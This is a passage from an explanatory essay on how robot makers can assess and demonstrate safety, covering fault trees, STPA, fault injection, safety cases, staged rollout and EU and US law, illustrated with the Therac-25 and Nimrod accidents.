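Since a maker can't wait for millions of hours of evidence, it has to work out in advance how its robot could hurt someone. One common method is a *fault tree*, in which engineers write the injury at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. If several events must happen together, the engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the events are independent. If any one event is enough, they add the probabilities, as long as these are small.

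Suppose a robot arm can hit a worker if its brake fails, which happens once in 10 million hours, or if its software commands the wrong movement, which happens once in 100,000 hours. The combined rate is about once in 99,000 hours. An engineer who leaves the software out of the risk diagram because they don't know its failure rate gets a diagram that looks complete but gives a rate of once in 10 million hours, about 100 times too low.

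This is essentially what AECL did, and Leveson and Turner warn that such analyses tend to leave out whatever is hard to quantify, even when it matters most. They advise designers never to let a single software error cause a catastrophe. Makers can apply this by assuming that the software will fail and checking whether anything else would prevent the injury. If nothing would, a more precise probability won't help, and the maker needs a weaker motor or a separate stop.

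Leveson later developed another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines commands as well as broken parts. For each command, engineers ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or end it at the wrong time. For example, engineers who ask when it would be dangerous for a robotaxi to pull over after a collision could think of a person trapped underneath, a situation Cruise's software handled badly.

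Any such analysis depends on the imagination of the people who do it. It can also produce hundreds of entries, most of them trivial, and a tired reviewer may skim past an important one.

### Fault injection

Engineers can test their analysis by deliberately causing faults in the robot, a method called *fault injection*. They might cover a camera lens, delay a message by half a second or send the controller a false joint position, then check whether the robot stops or slows down as intended.

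AECL did something like this after the Hamilton accident. Its engineers wired in the switch fault they suspected and found weaknesses in how the machine tracked its turntable. But they injected only that fault, and the software errors remained.

People who don't know how to use a machine properly often find faults that experienced users miss. The Chicago students made mistakes no experienced operator would have made, while the Tyler operator worked faster than AECL's own engineers. A robot maker could recruit both kinds of tester and pay a few other people to try to make the robot fail.

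Some faults will still go undetected. Ed Miller of the FDA observed that people had run the Therac-25 for thousands of hours without an accident, because the errors appeared only when an operator acted within a very short period. He concluded that testing was unlikely to find every such error, so designers must keep the errors from having catastrophic results.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Unlike a set of test reports, it must include the reasons the tests support that claim.

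Suppose a maker claims that its warehouse robot will hit a kneeling worker in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. It cites 3,000 varied trials without contact, which is just enough by the 3/n formula. The safety case should then list its assumptions, such as the lowest level of lighting, and state what would refute the claim, including contact in a new trial, a near miss at a customer's site, or a warehouse darker than the test hall. The maker commits in advance to a response to each, such as putting the barriers back.

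Makers have to commit in advance because people are good at explaining away bad news. If AECL had written down beforehand that any unexplained burn would cast doubt on its analysis, the question from Marietta should have prompted an investigation before the other five patients were hurt.

Critics object that the people who write a safety case already believe the machine is safe and will find evidence to support that belief. The best-known example is a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise.

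Makers are less likely to overrate a robot's safety if they list the evidence that would refute their safety claims, but they can still choose evidence that is unlikely to turn up. The list works better if someone else writes it, ideally a person whose career doesn't depend on the launch date.

### Independent assessment

J. A. Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute, suggested after the Therac-25 accidents that an independent panel should analyse any new type of accelerator before hospitals in a region could use it. He thought few hospital physicists had the time or resources to do the analysis themselves, and the same is surely true of a warehouse manager who buys a humanoid robot.

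Good independent advice was available in the Therac-25 case. In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. A Canadian regulator asked for one in November, as did the clinic's lawyer in January. AECL had not installed it when the two patients in Tyler received their overdoses. Assessors therefore need the power to stop a machine from being used, as well as the expertise to see what is wrong with it.

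Digit 4 passed an independent field evaluation on a customer's production line, which most humanoids have not done. But an evaluation applies only to the robot and installation that the assessors examined, so a design meant to work without barriers needs a new evaluation.

Assessors can also be too lenient when the maker pays them, and they may see only the documents the maker chooses to provide. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod's independent adviser as well as the company that wrote the safety case. Leveson and Turner argue that companies may stop working on safety once they have met the required standard, and that very strict standards can hold back progress and shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the government.

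### Incident reporting

AECL had no reliable way to follow up suspected accidents, so each hospital's report looked like an isolated problem. Hospitals had no legal duty to report accidents at the time. A US government study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA heard about less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Uber's managers likewise rarely checked on their operators before the Tempe crash.

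Makers can detect a danger long before anyone is hurt by logging near misses. Suppose a robot has injured nobody in 65,000 hours but has had 30 near misses, and engineers judge that one in 20 of these would normally end in a serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries is then 1.5, or about one per 43,000 hours. The one-in-20 figure is a guess, but even if it is ten times too high, the rate is still more than two per million hours.

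Workers may not report near misses if they expect blame, and a company that records everything can look worse than a careless rival. Lawyers may discourage engineers from writing down doubts that could later appear in court. Leveson and Turner suggest requiring every manufacturer to share such information, so that honest ones are at less of a disadvantage. They describe a US Air Force programme in which contractors had to give users a record of all safety-related failures, including those of similar systems, and keep it up to date.

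### Releasing a robot in stages

A maker can also limit how many people a mistake could harm. It might start with ten robots behind barriers, then run them at low speed near trained staff, and admit visitors only after that. Agility's early-access period for Digit 5 could serve as one such stage.

Small rollout stages mostly reveal frequent problems. Ten robots that each work 2,000 hours in a trial log 20,000 hours in total. If a hazard causes one serious injury per 100,000 hours, there is an 82% chance that the trial will end without one. Early customers also tend to be more careful than later ones, and their staff receive more attention from the maker.

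Staging therefore works best when each step requires more than an absence of injuries, such as a maximum rate of near misses and a successful round of fault injection. The maker should set these conditions before the trial and repeat the stages after a major software update. Without conditions set in advance, the maker is likely to start the next stage to meet a delivery date. AECL let hospitals return to normal procedures once it had modified the switches in September 1985, although it had never confirmed that the switches were the cause.

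### The law in the European Union

European law is moving towards more outside checks, but as of December 2026 several of the main rules do not yet apply. The Machinery Directive of 2006 covers most new robots until the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027.

Under the new regulation, makers must assess hazards that could arise from behaviour a machine is designed to develop after sale. Such a machine's controls must keep it within its defined task and space, record data about its safety decisions and keep that data for a year. Makers of most robots can still certify their own products, but an independent body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a network that learned to detect people before sale and has not changed since. A cautious maker would have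 it assessed anyway, because it can still fail to detect a person.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A warning in the manual might satisfy an inspector, but the research on supervision suggests that it wouldn't keep people alert for long.

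According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendments were also meant to reduce overlap with those laws, so robot makers need to check whether Article 14 binds them directly or machinery law applies instead.

The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product and can hold a maker liable for a faulty update. A court can presume that a robot was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence or broke mandatory safety rules. These rules give makers a reason to keep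 good records, although some may decide that it is legally safer not to look too closely for faults.

### The law in the United States

No federal law requires the maker of an ordinary factory or household robot to get approval before selling it. The main workplace duties fall on employers. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on the employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Industry standards for robots are voluntary unless a contract or a local rule requires them, and the one for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is unfinished.

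Federal reporting rules depend on where the robot is used. Employers must tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Companies that sell household products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA requires them to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

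After an injury, the victim can sue the maker under state law, as the families did in the Benavides case against Tesla. The threat of a $243 million verdict may make a large company more careful. It is a weaker deterrent for a start-up that expects to run out of money before any case reaches a jury.
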